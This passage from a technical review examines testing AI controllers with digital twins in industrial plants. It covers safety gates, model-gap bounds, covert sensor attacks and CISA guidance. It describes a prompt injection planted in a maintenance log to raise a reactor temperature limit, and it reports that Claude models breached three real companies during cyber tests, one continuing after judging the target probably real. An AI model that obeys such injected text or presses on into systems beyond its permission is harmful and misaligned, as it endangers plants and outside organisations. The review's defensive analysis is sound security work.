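$$L+m\le\hat{x}_{t+k}\le U-m,\qquad k=1,\ldots,10$$

with one forecast per second. The margin $m$ combines a fixed safety band with the error that the twin stayed within 99% of the time on data kept out of training. The pH limits are 6.75 and 7.25, and the margin is about 0.07. A forecast of 7.20 is inside the alarm limits, but the gate rejects it because the highest acceptable value is 7.18. A separate test rejects network changes that would take too long to install.

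The main attack was a slow network scan of 3,600 probes over 30 minutes. The researchers also ran each defence 50 times and counted how often the pH left its permitted range for at least two consecutive readings:

| Defence | Probes that reached a live address | Lost network packets | pH violations in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 0% | 0 |
| New addresses every 60 seconds | 35.2% | 12.30% | 16 |
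| Learned schedule without a twin | 12.4% | 5.90% | 5 |
| BALLAST | 14.8% | 0.08% | 0 |

BALLAST let slightly more probes through than the other learned defence because its gate blocked about 10% of proposed changes. Most of the reduction in lost packets came from a separate feature that briefly keeps old addresses working while messages finish.

Zero violations in 50 runs does not establish a zero risk. If each run has an independent probability $p$ of a violation, the largest value that would still give 50 clean runs at least 5% of the time is

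$$p=1-0.05^{1/50}\approx0.058$$

The true rate could therefore be as high as 5.8% per half-hour run, at 95% confidence. The difference between zero and five violations is also not quite statistically significant at the usual threshold ($p=0.056$). Removing the gate from BALLAST itself produced eight violations, which is more direct evidence that the gate helped.

The gate may not have needed a twin, because a network change disturbs communications for tens of milliseconds, while the tanks respond over minutes. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that checking whether the plant is currently near its setpoint might work almost as well as a ten-second forecast, but they did not test this.

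The complete process, from decision to new network rules, took 21.9 milliseconds on average on a workstation. Adding the slow-case times of the individual steps gave 37.1 milliseconds, within the 50-millisecond limit. The researchers did not measure the complete process on smaller computers or use industrial hardware. Published tests of commercial network switches suggest that some would handle the changes much more slowly, and some confirm a new rule before it takes effect. With such switches, the gate could approve a change based on the wrong timing.

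BALLAST does not make production decisions, such as choosing a pump speed or valve position. It also does not inspect the commands that pass through the network, so someone who already knows a controller's real address could still send that controller a harmful command. Its results are weak evidence about gates for production decisions, because a new reactor setpoint can affect the plant for hours.

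### Hostile text in logs and manuals

A language-model agent may read maintenance notes, manuals and alarm descriptions before it proposes an action, and any of these could contain a prompt injection. For example, someone could add a note to a log stating that a reactor's temperature limit has risen from 90 to 110 °C for a trial, leading the agent to propose 105 °C. A checker will reject this proposal if it keeps the 90 °C limit in its own protected settings, but will allow it if software has filled in the checker's limits from the same documents.

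Vyas and colleagues built their plant database from structured information, which took considerable effort. They mention that language models could extract the same information from ordinary documents. This would save work, but a sentence planted in one of those documents could then alter the limits unless an engineer reviewed every change to them.

Even a well-protected checker cannot stop every attack of this kind, because a harmful action may be within all the limits. Cutting the reactor's inflow was a correct response to fouling, but hostile text could cause an agent to do it in a healthy plant. The twin would correctly predict a safe, cooler reactor, and the owner would lose production. Hostile text could also make the agent produce invalid proposals until it ran out of attempts and triggered the fallback.

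Vyas and colleagues list protection against prompt injection as a requirement for industrial use, but did not test any attacks. A useful test would plant hostile text in the agent's documents and record unsafe and unnecessary actions. The checker should receive only numbers and commands from a fixed list, so that injected text cannot reach it.

### Safe in the twin, unsafe in the plant

Any difference between the twin and the real plant can lead the gate to approve a harmful action. Suppose an agent proposes a higher inflow that would make a reactor produce 90 kW of heat. In the twin, the cooling system can remove 100 kW, so the twin predicts that the temperature will stay under control, but fouling has reduced the real capacity to 80 kW. If the reactor holds two tonnes of liquid with the heat capacity of water, the extra 10 kW will warm it by about 4 °C an hour.

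A perfect twin could make the same mistake if it simulated only a few seconds ahead. In ten seconds, the temperature would rise by about 0.01 °C, far too little to approach a limit. The forecast has to cover the time the action needs to take effect, but small errors in the model have more time to grow in a longer forecast.

BALLAST's margin allows for ordinary forecast errors, but it was not always enough when the researchers altered the twin to imitate worn equipment. A 10% error in pump efficiency led to one violation in 50 runs, and a combination of faults led to five. New kinds of fault are harder still to handle. The gate designed by Vyas and colleagues includes the current fault in its simulation, so someone must have modelled it beforehand.

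### False data in both the agent and the twin

The agent and the twin often use the same sensor readings. If a reading is false, simulating an action first gives little protection, as with the grid agents.

BALLAST includes a check based on conservation of mass. If $V$ is the volume of water implied by the level reading, and $q_{\text{in}}$ and $q_{\text{out}}$ are the expected flows, it calculates

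$$r=\left|\frac{dV}{dt}-q_{\text{in}}+q_{\text{out}}\right|$$

A value of $r$ above 0.35 m³ an hour is suspicious. With an inflow of 2.5 m³ an hour and an outflow of 1.8, the volume should rise by 0.7 m³ an hour. A frozen level reading gives $r=0.7$, which exceeds the threshold. If the false reading instead shows a rise of 0.4 m³ an hour, $r$ is only 0.3 and the check misses it. In a tank with a floor area of 1.5 m², the true level would be 200 mm above the reading after an hour. Lowering the threshold would make such an attack harder to hide, but ordinary measurement errors would cause more false alarms.

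The researchers also tested attacks that corrupted up to 10% of the records used to retrain the twin. With their defences in place, the twin approved an unsafe change in 12.1% of trials, down from 78.5%. The researchers do not claim protection against an attacker who alters sensor readings and command records together so that the mass balance still holds.

### A check that is slower than the process

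An approval applies to the state of the plant when the check began. If a temperature is rising by 0.1 °C a second, it will be about 5 °C higher after the 52 seconds that GPT-4.1-mini took in the average reactor run. An action that was safe at the original temperature may be too weak at the new one.

A designer can start the simulation from the state expected when the action will reach the plant. The software can also cancel an approval if the readings have changed too much in the meantime. Neither measure helps if the process leaves no time to decide. In Smith's chemical-plant experiments, some attackers disrupted production in 25 seconds, less than half the time of an average reactor run.

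Vyas and colleagues consider their method suitable for slow batch processes and supervisory decisions, but not for systems that must respond in milliseconds. Conventional loops and the safety instrumented system must keep working while the agent and twin are running. BALLAST's check is fast enough for its 500-millisecond control cycle, but the same rule would allow only 10 milliseconds for the check in a plant with a 100-millisecond cycle, and the check took more than twice that on the workstation.

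### Keeping the test twin off live networks

Hostile test inputs can make an agent do things that nobody would allow in a real plant, so the twin used for these tests must be unable to reach one. In cybersecurity testing, a similar separation between tests and real systems has failed by accident. On 30 July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations during such tests. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026), two of the organisations had not noticed until Anthropic contacted them.

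The tests should have been isolated from the internet, and the models were told they had no access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that neither it nor its testing partner, Irregular, knew about the error at the time. In some runs, a model concluded that a real company was part of the exercise. In one incident, a model continued after working out that the system was probably real.

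These tests did not involve industrial equipment, but the same mistake could be especially dangerous with a digital twin. A twin needs data from its plant and may use the same equipment names and network addresses. If the data link also lets commands through to the plant, an instruction meant for a simulated valve could be valid for the real one, and the agent might have no way to tell which valve it was controlling.

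SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* quotes Collin Hogue-Spears of the software-security company Black Duck, who argues that "a model's own judgement is not a containment control." He recommends blocking outbound connections by default and recording every attempted connection. For a twin, this means using recorded data or hardware that carries data only from the plant to the twin, and keeping real passwords out of the twin.

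A twin that screens live actions cannot be isolated in this way, because approved commands have to reach the plant. Hostile tests therefore need a separate copy. Before each series of tests, engineers should try to connect to the plant from that copy and confirm that they can't.

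## What digital-twin testing can and cannot reveal

Engineers can use an isolated copy of a twin to push a controller into states they would never risk in a working plant. The practice is older than the term "digital twin". *Digital Twin AI* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts the simulations that helped NASA bring the Apollo 13 crew home in 1970 as an early example.

A twin also makes controllers easier to compare. Two controllers tested in turn at a real site never have quite the same weather, but in a twin both can run under identical weather, faults and sensor noise, so any difference in the results comes from the controllers.

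Engineers can also test rare combinations of faults. Suppose a pump and a sensor each fail once in ten years, independently, and each repair takes a day. Both will be out of service together about once in 18,000 years. In a twin, an engineer can start a run with both already broken.

Finally, engineers can repeat old tests after every update to the controller. These regression tests are particularly important for a neural network, because retraining can change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the reason for the update. For a controller that retrains daily, like the one Luo and colleagues tested, engineers could automatically rerun saved scenarios that caused past failures before each new version takes over.

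When a test in a twin reveals a failure, engineers can trace the cause and check whether the real plant has the same weakness. A test that reveals no failure is harder to interpret.

### The model gap and the simulation lemma

A controller that does well in the twin may do worse in the plant because the twin does not match the plant exactly. The simulation lemma, a result from reinforcement learning, gives an upper bound on how much worse. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) states the lemma for two models, here the plant and its twin, that have the same states and actions but behave slightly differently.

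Let $V$ be the controller's expected total reward in the plant and $\hat V$ its expected total reward in the twin, with each step's reward between 0 and 1. The twin's expected reward is wrong by at most $\epsilon_R$ at any step. Its probabilities for the next state are wrong by at most $\epsilon_T$, which is the sum of the absolute errors over all possible next states (the L1 distance). With discount factor $\gamma$, the original lemma is

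$$|V-\hat V|\le\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

If $\gamma=0.99$, the highest possible total is $1/(1-0.99)=100$. Suppose the twin has the rewards exactly right and $\epsilon_T=0.001$. The bound is then

$$\frac{0.99\times0.001}{2\times0.01^2}=4.95$$

A controller that scores 90 in the twin would therefore score between about 85 and 95 in the plant. If $\epsilon_T$ rises to 0.02, the bound becomes 99, which is useless because two scores between 0 and 100 can differ by at most 100.

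Lobel and Parr show that the original bound is too pessimistic for large errors. Its proof lets the twin misplace the same amount of probability at every step, even after the total has passed 100%. They instead track the overlap, the share of probability on which the two models still agree. At least $1-\epsilon_T/2$ of the overlap survives each step. With $\epsilon_T=0.02$, at least 37% is left after 100 steps. This leads to a tighter bound:

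$$|V-\hat V|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}$$

The possible error is 4.7 points out of 100 for $\epsilon_T=0.001$ and 49.7 for $\epsilon_T=0.02$. The second figure is at least informative, but it is far too large for a safety decision.

Lobel and Parr give a two-state example that reaches this bound exactly, so no general bound can be tighter. In a plant version of the example, the twin always stays in normal operation and earns a reward of 1 at every step. The real plant has a 0.05% chance per step of breaking down permanently, after which it earns nothing. The twin's probabilities for the two states are each wrong by 0.0005, so $\epsilon_T=0.001$, and the score falls from 100 in the twin to 95.3 in the plant. If the chance of a breakdown were 1% per step, the score would fall to 50.3.

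A controller trained in the twin can fall short of the best possible controller for the plant by up to twice the bound, or 9.4 points in the first case.

A total score can also hide a rare accident. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that if the twin misplaces at most $\delta = \epsilon_T/2$ of the probability at each step, its estimate of the chance that the plant has shut down by the end of an $H$-step run is off by at most $H\delta$. With $\delta=0.0005$, this limit is 0.5 percentage points after ten steps. For a controller that acts every five minutes, it is 14.4 points after a day and reaches 100 after a week.

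Short simulations are therefore much easier to trust. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that some researchers simulate fewer than ten steps at a time in a learned model for this reason. It also gives a version of the lemma with an extra term for the difference between the controller under test and the one that produced the training data. This term could be large for an AI controller tested in a twin fitted to years of ordinary operation.

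### Measuring the gap in practice

The lemma is hard to apply to a real plant because $\epsilon_T$ is a worst case over all states. The Darmstadt simulator's energy totals over two days were within 6% of measurements, but that does not limit the error in the worst five minutes.

The L1 distance is also a poor measure for a twin that predicts one exact value. If the twin predicts 70.0 °C and the plant reaches 70.1 °C, the two predictions have no overlap, so the distance is 2, its maximum. An engineer needs a bound that treats a small temperature error as small. Suppose each forecast step adds an error of at most $\delta$ and multiplies any existing error by at most $L$. After $n$ steps, the error is at most

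$$\delta\,(1+L+\cdots+L^{n-1})=\delta\,\frac{L^n-1}{L-1}$$

With $L=1.11$, the constant for the stirred-tank reactor described earlier, the bound is 17 times the one-step error after ten steps and about 1,700 times after fifty. With $L=0.9$, it never exceeds ten times the one-step error. A twin can therefore be useful for long tests of a plant that settles by itself but nearly useless for equally long tests of an unstable plant. Good feedback control may reduce $L$, but testers cannot assume that it will when the test attacks the feedback.

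Digital twins deliberately leave out some features of the real system. *An Emulation-Anchored Digital Twin Testbed for Cyberattack and Defense Analysis* (Rawat, Bairagi and colleagues, 2026) describes a software copy of a hospital's medical, office and building-control networks. The copy does not model the timing of real PLC hardware, physical sensor noise, heat and electrical behaviour, the inertia of actuators or vendors' firmware. In one test, an attack spread from the internet-facing network to a software PLC and sent it random values. This usefully tested the network's defences but could not realistically show how the temperature in a ward would have changed.

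### How many hours a test needs

Even a perfect twin needs a very long test to support a claim about rare failures. Suppose a controller runs for $T$ hours without a dangerous failure. If such failures occur at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the probability of seeing none is $e^{-\lambda T}$. The same reasoning as for BALLAST's 50 clean runs gives an upper limit, at 95% confidence, of

$$\lambda=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{T}\approx\frac{3}{T}$$

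Under the statistical rule of three, a tester needs 3 million failure-free hours, or about 342 years, to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one per million hours. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours.

Industrial safety engineers work with targets of this size. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for protective functions. For functions that operate continuously, each level sets a maximum rate of dangerous failures:

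| Level | Maximum rate of dangerous failures | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 1,000 twins at ten times real speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 30 hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 per million hours | 3 million | 300 hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 per 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,000 hours (125 days) |
| SIL 4 | 1 per 100 million hours | 300 million | 30,000 hours (3.4 years) |

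Engineers normally prove a safety integrity level by calculating hardware failure rates from component data and following strict design procedures, rather than by waiting for failures. This is difficult for a neural network, which has no comparable parts with known failure rates, so engineers have to rely more on testing.

Live trials are far too short to verify these targets. The 840-hour trial at Yokkaichi could show, at 95% confidence, only that failures occur less often than about once every 12 days. Four years of trouble-free operation would lower that limit to about once every 16 months if the same version of the controller had run throughout, but the version changed during that time.

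A thousand twins running at ten times real speed would simulate 3 million hours in less than two weeks. The runs have to differ, since a thousand runs under identical conditions reveal no more than one. A twin that contains real controller software may have to run at normal speed, and the same test would then take 125 days.

More importantly, the result applies only to failures in the twin. Suppose again that the controller acts every five minutes and the twin misplaces up to 0.05% of the probability at each step. In one hour, the chance of failure in the plant could exceed the twin's estimate by

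$$12\times0.0005=0.006$$

This is 6,000 times the target of one in a million. Running the twin for longer would not reduce it. At this level of reliability, a small gap between the twin and the real system matters much more than the number of simulated hours.

The rule of three also assumes that conditions occur about as often in testing as in real operation, and that failures happen by chance. An attacker who has found a sequence of readings that trips the plant can reuse it at any time, so a failure that would happen by accident once in a million hours might happen on every attempt.

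### Attacks outside the search

A search for attacks can find only those that the tester's assumptions allow. If the attacker in the test can only shift readings by 2%, the search will not find an attack that delays commands.

The attacks that a search finds also depend on the goal testers set for the attacker. A search that rewards only a plant shutdown may overlook a small change that wears out a pump over several months or wastes a tenth of the plant's steam. Testers need separate searches for physical damage, lost production and poor product quality, with enough simulated time for each kind of harm to appear.

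Even within the assumptions, a search covers only a small part of the possible attacks. There are 101,270 ways to choose four of the 41 Tennessee Eastman measurements. If the attacker can shift each chosen measurement up or down and start in any of the day's 480 three-minute steps, there are about 778 million possible attacks, not counting those that change size or direction partway through. A directed search avoids trying them all, but it may miss a harmful attack that is unlike any it has tried.

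### An attack that the readings do not show

A twin can also act as a monitor. It predicts each reading and triggers an alarm when the residual, the difference between the predicted and actual readings, is large. An attacker who understands the plant well enough can avoid triggering this alarm.

Consider a tank with a normal water level of 50 cm. Let $d_k$ be the difference from that level at step $k$, and let $u_k$ be the controller's change to the inflow, in centimetres of water per step. Some of any extra water drains away, so the level follows

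$$d_{k+1}=0.9\,d_k+u_k$$

The attacker secretly adds 1 cm of water per step through the inlet valve. To hide it, the attacker calculates how much extra water the attack has left in the tank:

$$s_{k+1}=0.9\,s_k+1,\qquad s_0=0$$

The attacker then subtracts $s_k$ from the level reading, so the controller receives $d_k-s_k$. The real level now follows $d_{k+1}=0.9\,d_k+u_k+1$. Subtracting the attacker's equation gives

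$$d_{k+1}-s_{k+1}=0.9\,(d_k-s_k)+u_k$$

The false reading obeys the same equation as a normal tank. It matches the twin's prediction at every step, and the controller has no reason to act:

| Step | True level | Reading | Twin's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 cm | 50.0 cm | 50.0 cm |
| 1 | 51.0 cm | 50.0 cm | 50.0 cm |
| 5 | 54.1 cm | 50.0 cm | 50.0 cm |
| 10 | 56.5 cm | 50.0 cm | 50.0 cm |
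| 16 | 58.1 cm | 50.0 cm | 50.0 cm |

If the tank is 58 cm deep, it overflows at step 16. The attack would work equally well against a learned controller, a PID loop or a human operator watching the same screen.

Control engineers call this a covert attack. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025) describes the general form, in which the attacker adds a signal to the commands and subtracts its predicted effect from the readings. According to the review, the possible damage has no upper limit in these models if the attacker knows the plant perfectly.

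An attacker usually has a model gap too. Suppose the attacker thinks the factor is 0.88 instead of 0.9. The calculated correction is then slightly too small, and the reading begins to rise. If the controller does not react to such a small change and the monitor raises an alarm at a difference of 0.6 cm, the alarm comes at step 12, when the real level is 57.2 cm. The operators then have four steps left before the tank overflows. Keeping detailed plant models secret can therefore help, but relying on that secrecy is risky.

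### How many sensors the attacker needs

*An Online Approach to Cyberattack Detection and Localization in Smart Grid* (2021) cites a proof that covert attacks on a linear system are undetectable if the attacker knows its dynamics fully and can alter every sensor. Some hidden attacks need much less access.

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the exact condition for a linear system without noise. If $y(x,u,t)$ is the reading at time $t$ after the plant starts in state $x$ under attack $u$, the attack is undetectable when two starting states $x_1$ and $x_2$ exist such that

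$$y(x_1,u,t)=y(x_2,0,t)\quad\text{for all }t$$

The readings during the attack are the same as those of a healthy plant that started in a different state, so no monitor that relies on those readings can tell the two cases apart, however much computing power it has.

In one example, a simulated attacker takes water from a reservoir in a model network with 119 pipes and seven pressure sensors. The attacker alters one sensor's readings and adjusts a pump to restore the pressure elsewhere, so the other six sensors show nothing unusual even though their readings are true. In another example, only one of three generators in a small grid is monitored. An attack on two other points in the grid makes the other two generators unstable while the monitored one runs normally.

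Operators sometimes add small random test signals to their commands and check that the readings respond. This works against a replay attack, because old recordings do not contain the new response. *Application of the unified control and detection framework* (2021) points out that replay also depends on the plant being in a steady state, since old readings would otherwise look out of place. Test signals do not help against the tank attack, because the true response to them passes through to the reading and the attacker subtracts only the effect of the added water. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that test signals cannot reveal an attack that meets their condition.

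*Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* discusses a different kind of watermark that can help, in which the sensor signal passes through a secret filter before it crosses the network. An attacker who does not know the filter subtracts the wrong correction. This works only while the filter stays secret and the attacker cannot reach the sensor before the signal enters the filter.

An attacker may not need to alter the commands. The 2021 paper *Experimental evaluation of sensor attacks and defense mechanisms in feedback systems* assumes an attacker who can read and alter the sensor signals and knows the plant, controller and detector. After estimating the controller's internal state, this attacker can set the residual to any chosen value, including one just below the alarm threshold. The assumption is deliberately strong because a defender cannot be sure what an attacker will eventually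 learn.

In the 14-bus grid model, a standard research network with 14 connection points, a monitor that looks at each moment's readings separately can miss an attack that alters only four measurements. Pasqualetti and colleagues show that a monitor that also uses the grid's dynamics will detect any set of false measurements if it has one generator-angle reading that the attacker cannot alter. One well-protected sensor may therefore be more useful than many ordinary ones. The detection result applies to attacks on measurements in a linear model. Attacks on the equipment itself are a harder problem.

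### Running the real controller software

Most twins represent the controller by its inputs and outputs, so a test will miss malicious code hidden in the software unless the code does something visible during the run. Udeshi, Raz and colleagues (2026), in *Sandbox-Enabled Digital Twin for Cyber-Physical Systems*, address this by running unmodified controller software in an emulated computer and connecting its inputs and outputs to a simulated plant.

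Their test used OpenPLC, an open-source PLC program, to control one generator in the 14-bus grid model. Three seconds into the 60-second run, the experimenters added a 20 MW load at a distant point in the grid, and the controller adjusted the generator's power. The system recorded processor activity, requests to the operating system, disk use and network traffic on the same clock as the grid's frequency and power.

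The records of system requests and network traffic clearly showed the controller's repeating cycle of reading inputs, calculating and sending outputs. Processor activity had occasional spikes that did not coincide with anything in the grid, so Udeshi and colleagues attribute them to the operating system. Such spikes could easily cause false alarms in a detector that monitors processor activity.

The experiment shows that such recordings can be made, but it did not include an attack or test a detector. Malicious code that waits for a rare plant state would stay hidden until a test produced that state. The experiment also used a conventional controller with two tuning constants rather than a neural network. A neural network makes the same kinds of system requests whether its decision is good or bad, so these recordings would probably reveal altered software more easily than a badly trained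 policy. The grid model is a plain simulator, despite the paper's title.

### Detecting small shifts in the readings

An attacker who lacks perfect knowledge may try to keep each residual small. Kreso, Tarif and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, look for changes in a whole group of residuals. They fitted a linear model to normal operating data and used it to predict each new reading. Their detector compares the last 60 residuals with the normal pattern using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

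$$D=\frac12\left[\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}\hat\Sigma)-p+\hat\mu^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\hat\mu+\ln\frac{\det\Sigma}{\det\hat\Sigma}\right]$$

Here $p$ is the number of sensors, and $\Sigma$ describes the normal spread and correlations of the residuals. $\hat\mu$ is the average of the last 60 residuals, and $\hat\Sigma$ describes their spread and correlations. The term with $\hat\mu$ grows if the residuals drift to one side. The other terms reflect changes in their spread or correlations.

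Suppose one sensor's residuals normally have a standard deviation of 1 mm, and an attack shifts them by 0.5 mm. The shift is too small to notice in any single reading, but it stands out clearly in the average of 60 independent residuals, which has a standard deviation of only 0.13 mm.

Kreso and colleagues tested the detector on recorded attacks from SWaT, the water-treatment testbed, and WADI, a water-distribution testbed:

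| Measure | SWaT | WADI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alarms that were correct (precision) | 91.0% | 78.5% |
| Share of attack data detected (recall) | 76.6% | 50.5% |
| Combined score (F1) | 0.832 | 0.615 |
| Combined score of the best neural-network detector compared | 0.825 | 0.602 |

The detector performed slightly better overall than the best neural network and took 0.12 milliseconds per step on a desktop processor instead of 75. In a long SWaT attack on a water level, it raised the alarm after 43.5 seconds instead of 88, though even that would have been too late to stop some of Smith's attackers.

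The detection method still missed almost a quarter of the attack data on SWaT and half on WADI. Kreso and colleagues partly blame three WADI attacks that were smaller than the normal noise. The WADI calculation also used only 60 residuals for each of 127 sensors, too few to estimate all the correlations, so the result depends partly on a small constant that the researchers added to make the formula work.

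The threshold allowed false alarms in 1% of normal windows. At that rate, a detector that checked once a second would flag 864 normal windows a day, although many of these would be consecutive and count as one alarm. A change of operating mode may also cause false alarms.

The attacks came from existing recordings, so none of the attackers knew about this detector. A covert attack like the one on the tank would not change the residuals, so the divergence would stay the same too. Better statistics make it harder for an attacker with an imperfect model to hide, but they cannot recover information that the readings do not contain.

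### Checking whether a security twin is still accurate

A security twin models how an intruder could move through a network. It represents each computer as a point and each possible attack step as a link with a probability of success. These probabilities often come from general severity scores, which do not measure how well a particular computer is protected.

Sammartino and Pasquini (2026), in *HAVE*, replace some of the estimates with measurements. Their system runs harmless versions of known attacks on a copy of a computer and restores the copy before each trial. It then combines the measured success rate $\hat p$ with the earlier estimate $p_0$:

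$$p=\alpha\,\hat p+(1-\alpha)\,p_0$$

The weight $\alpha$ increases as the measurement becomes more certain. For example, one attack had an initial estimate of 85% but failed in all 100 trials. With $\alpha=0.963$, the new estimate was about 3%.

In an example network with five points, the updates raised the estimated chance of an intruder reaching the plant's operator screen from 39.8% to 89.1%. There were two routes to the computer just before that screen, and the old estimates had directed attention to the wrong one. The updates lowered the estimated chance of success along that route from 75% to about 1% and raised it along the other from 54% to 95%.

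The network was a constructed example, so nobody knows how close 89.1% is to the true figure for a real plant. After 100 failed trials, the 95% confidence interval still allowed a success rate of up to 3.7%. The method tests only known attacks for which someone has written a trial, and Sammartino and Pasquini treat the measured success rate as a lower limit on how vulnerable a computer is.

For industrial equipment, the trials run on virtual copies to avoid disrupting the plant, so an outdated copy would give misleading results. The method does not yet work for controllers that cannot run in a virtual machine with saved states. It also does not model the physical process, so even an accurate estimate of an intruder's chance of reaching the operator screen does not show whether the AI controller would respond safely to what the intruder did next.

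### What hardware tests and live trials add

Testing in a digital twin cannot prove that a controller is safe, but finding one dangerous response before deployment can make the testing worthwhile. Other tests can cover some of what the twin leaves out.

Hardware-in-the-loop tests can reveal faults in the real controller's timing, firmware and communications. Rawat and colleagues describe several such testbeds for power grids, including one that connects a grid's energy management system to a real-time simulator for tests of false data and blocked communications. The equipment is expensive and hard to reconfigure, and it runs in real time, so it cannot provide millions of test hours. Testers can also see little of what the software is doing internally, which an emulated controller would show. The plant is still simulated, so errors in the model of its physics remain.

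In a staged live trial, engineers can measure the digital twin's errors under the AI's decisions instead of the old controller's if the twin runs alongside the plant and predicts each reading in advance. They can then correct the twin or leave wider safety margins. The trial has to stay within safe conditions, so it cannot measure how accurate the twin is when the plant is close to an explosion or a blackout. The twin's predictions for those conditions still depend on physical theory, past accidents and tests of individual components.

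### Independent protection

An independent protective system reduces how much the other tests have to prove. Suppose the target is one dangerous accident per million hours, and the protective system fails to act on at most one demand in 100. IEC 61508 sets this limit for SIL 2 functions that act only when something goes wrong. The controller can then cause a dangerous situation up to once in 10,000 hours:

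$$\frac{1}{10{,}000}\times\frac{1}{100}=\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

By the rule of three, testers now need 30,000 failure-free hours instead of 3 million. A thousand twins running at ten times real speed would finish in three hours. The acceptable model gap is also 100 times larger. This gain matters more because extra computing time cannot reduce the gap.

In the tank example, the protection could be a float switch at 57 cm, wired directly to a shut-off valve. It would close the valve at step 12, four steps before the overflow, even though every reading on the operators' screen was false. The switch would not need to detect the attack or contain a model of the tank.

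The calculation works only if the controller and the protective system fail independently. Suppose that in 5% of dangerous situations, the same cause also disables the protection, perhaps because both depend on one sensor. The protection then fails in about 6% of cases instead of 1%, and accidents are six times as frequent as the target. An attacker would look for this kind of shared weakness. Engineers can look for it first by falsifying each sensor's readings and cutting each network link in turn, then checking that the protective system still acts. They can do this in the twin and then on the test hardware.

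## The 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology from CISA and its partners

In December 2025, nine government agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, joint advice on bringing AI into industrial plants, including how to test it first. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre wrote it in collaboration with the United States National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the national cyber security agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

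The advice is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and waterworks. It focuses on machine learning, language models and AI agents, though operators can also apply it to older statistical or rule-based automation. It is voluntary, and its disclaimer leaves existing legal duties unchanged. The contributors were BP, some unnamed Australian infrastructure organisations and five technology companies (Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks). All five technology companies sell network or security products, so they may gain if operators follow the advice.

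### The four principles

- **Understand AI.** Operators should learn how AI can fail in a plant, train their staff and agree with suppliers who is responsible for what.
- **Consider whether AI suits the job.** They should first check whether an established technology would do, then protect their plant data and have vendors disclose any AI in their products.
- **Govern and test it.** They should assign responsibilities, add AI to existing security procedures and keep testing it.
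- **Keep oversight and failsafes.** People should monitor the AI, and the plant should stay safe if the AI fails.

To illustrate the second principle, CISA describes an imaginary company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company aims to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. Its safety requirements are vaguer, since it says false alarms should be "rare" but gives no figure.

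The missing figure matters, and CISA separately advises operators to compare false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a model checks a generator every hour, and a fault is developing in one hour out of 1,000. If the model detects 90% of faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal hours, it will produce about 11 false alarms for every correct one, and operators may start to ignore its alarms.

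### The test sequence

CISA advises operators to begin testing AI on equipment built for that purpose. Early tests can be low-fidelity, leaving out much of the plant's behaviour, so that developers can change the AI and retest it quickly. As the system matures, operators can use more realistic non-production systems, including hardware in the loop. The AI should enter production only after "sufficient" testing elsewhere, and CISA treats that move as a further stage of testing.

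For an AI controller that sets pump speeds at a waterworks, the first test could simulate the tank level with a simple equation and run thousands of times overnight. This would catch a controller that empties the tank whenever demand rises. A later test could connect the real PLC to a real-time simulation and reveal commands that arrive too late. A limited trial at the waterworks could then expose errors in the simulation. Virtualised controllers would be enough to check that the AI and the PLC use the same communication protocol, since that check doesn't depend on how the water behaves.

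Operators can also rely partly on a vendor's tests, but CISA tells them to ask whether those tests covered details such as operating-system versions and protocols. A controller that worked with one version of the PLC software may fail with another.

CISA also recommends that operators keep validating AI models in simulated environments before deployment. It does not mention digital twins, though a well-maintained twin would suit this repeated testing. It also recommends that operators avoid exposing production data in test environments, which makes twins harder to maintain because they need such data to stay accurate. The concern is reasonable, because a detailed twin contains much of what the attacker in the water-tank example needed to know. An operator could protect the twin as strictly as the plant's logic diagrams and other engineering records, which CISA describes as highly valuable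 to attackers.

The guidance gives only brief advice on testing AI systems against attacks. It recommends that operators regularly update their threat models, which describe who might attack the system and how, to include attacks such as adversarial inputs and data poisoning. CISA refers security teams to ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the research organisation MITRE, but does not explain how to turn an entry into a test for a plant.

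The guidance also recommends updating AI models with new plant data. This can correct for drift, the loss of accuracy as the plant changes. But it also gives an attacker another chance to poison the data, so operators would need to check new data before using it.

### Human approval of active control

CISA's central advice on active systems is to "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop." It cites safety and delays as the reasons but does not ban such control. Where AI changes control logic, CISA recommends points where a person can intervene, based on safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes in the plant's state. NSA (2025) asks for a human in the loop for "critical decisions" in its announcement of the guidance, which is narrower than requiring approval of every command.

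The difference matters for a controller that acts often. The Darmstadt agent makes a decision every 180 seconds, or 480 times a day. Checking each decision for one minute would take a person eight hours a day, and that person might soon approve decisions without really checking them. An operator could instead require approval only for unusual actions, such as starting a unit when two temperature sensors disagree.

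The Yokkaichi controller moves valves without approval for each movement, although operators can stop it. CISA advises operators to limit systems of this kind, but it does not say how much independent control is too much.

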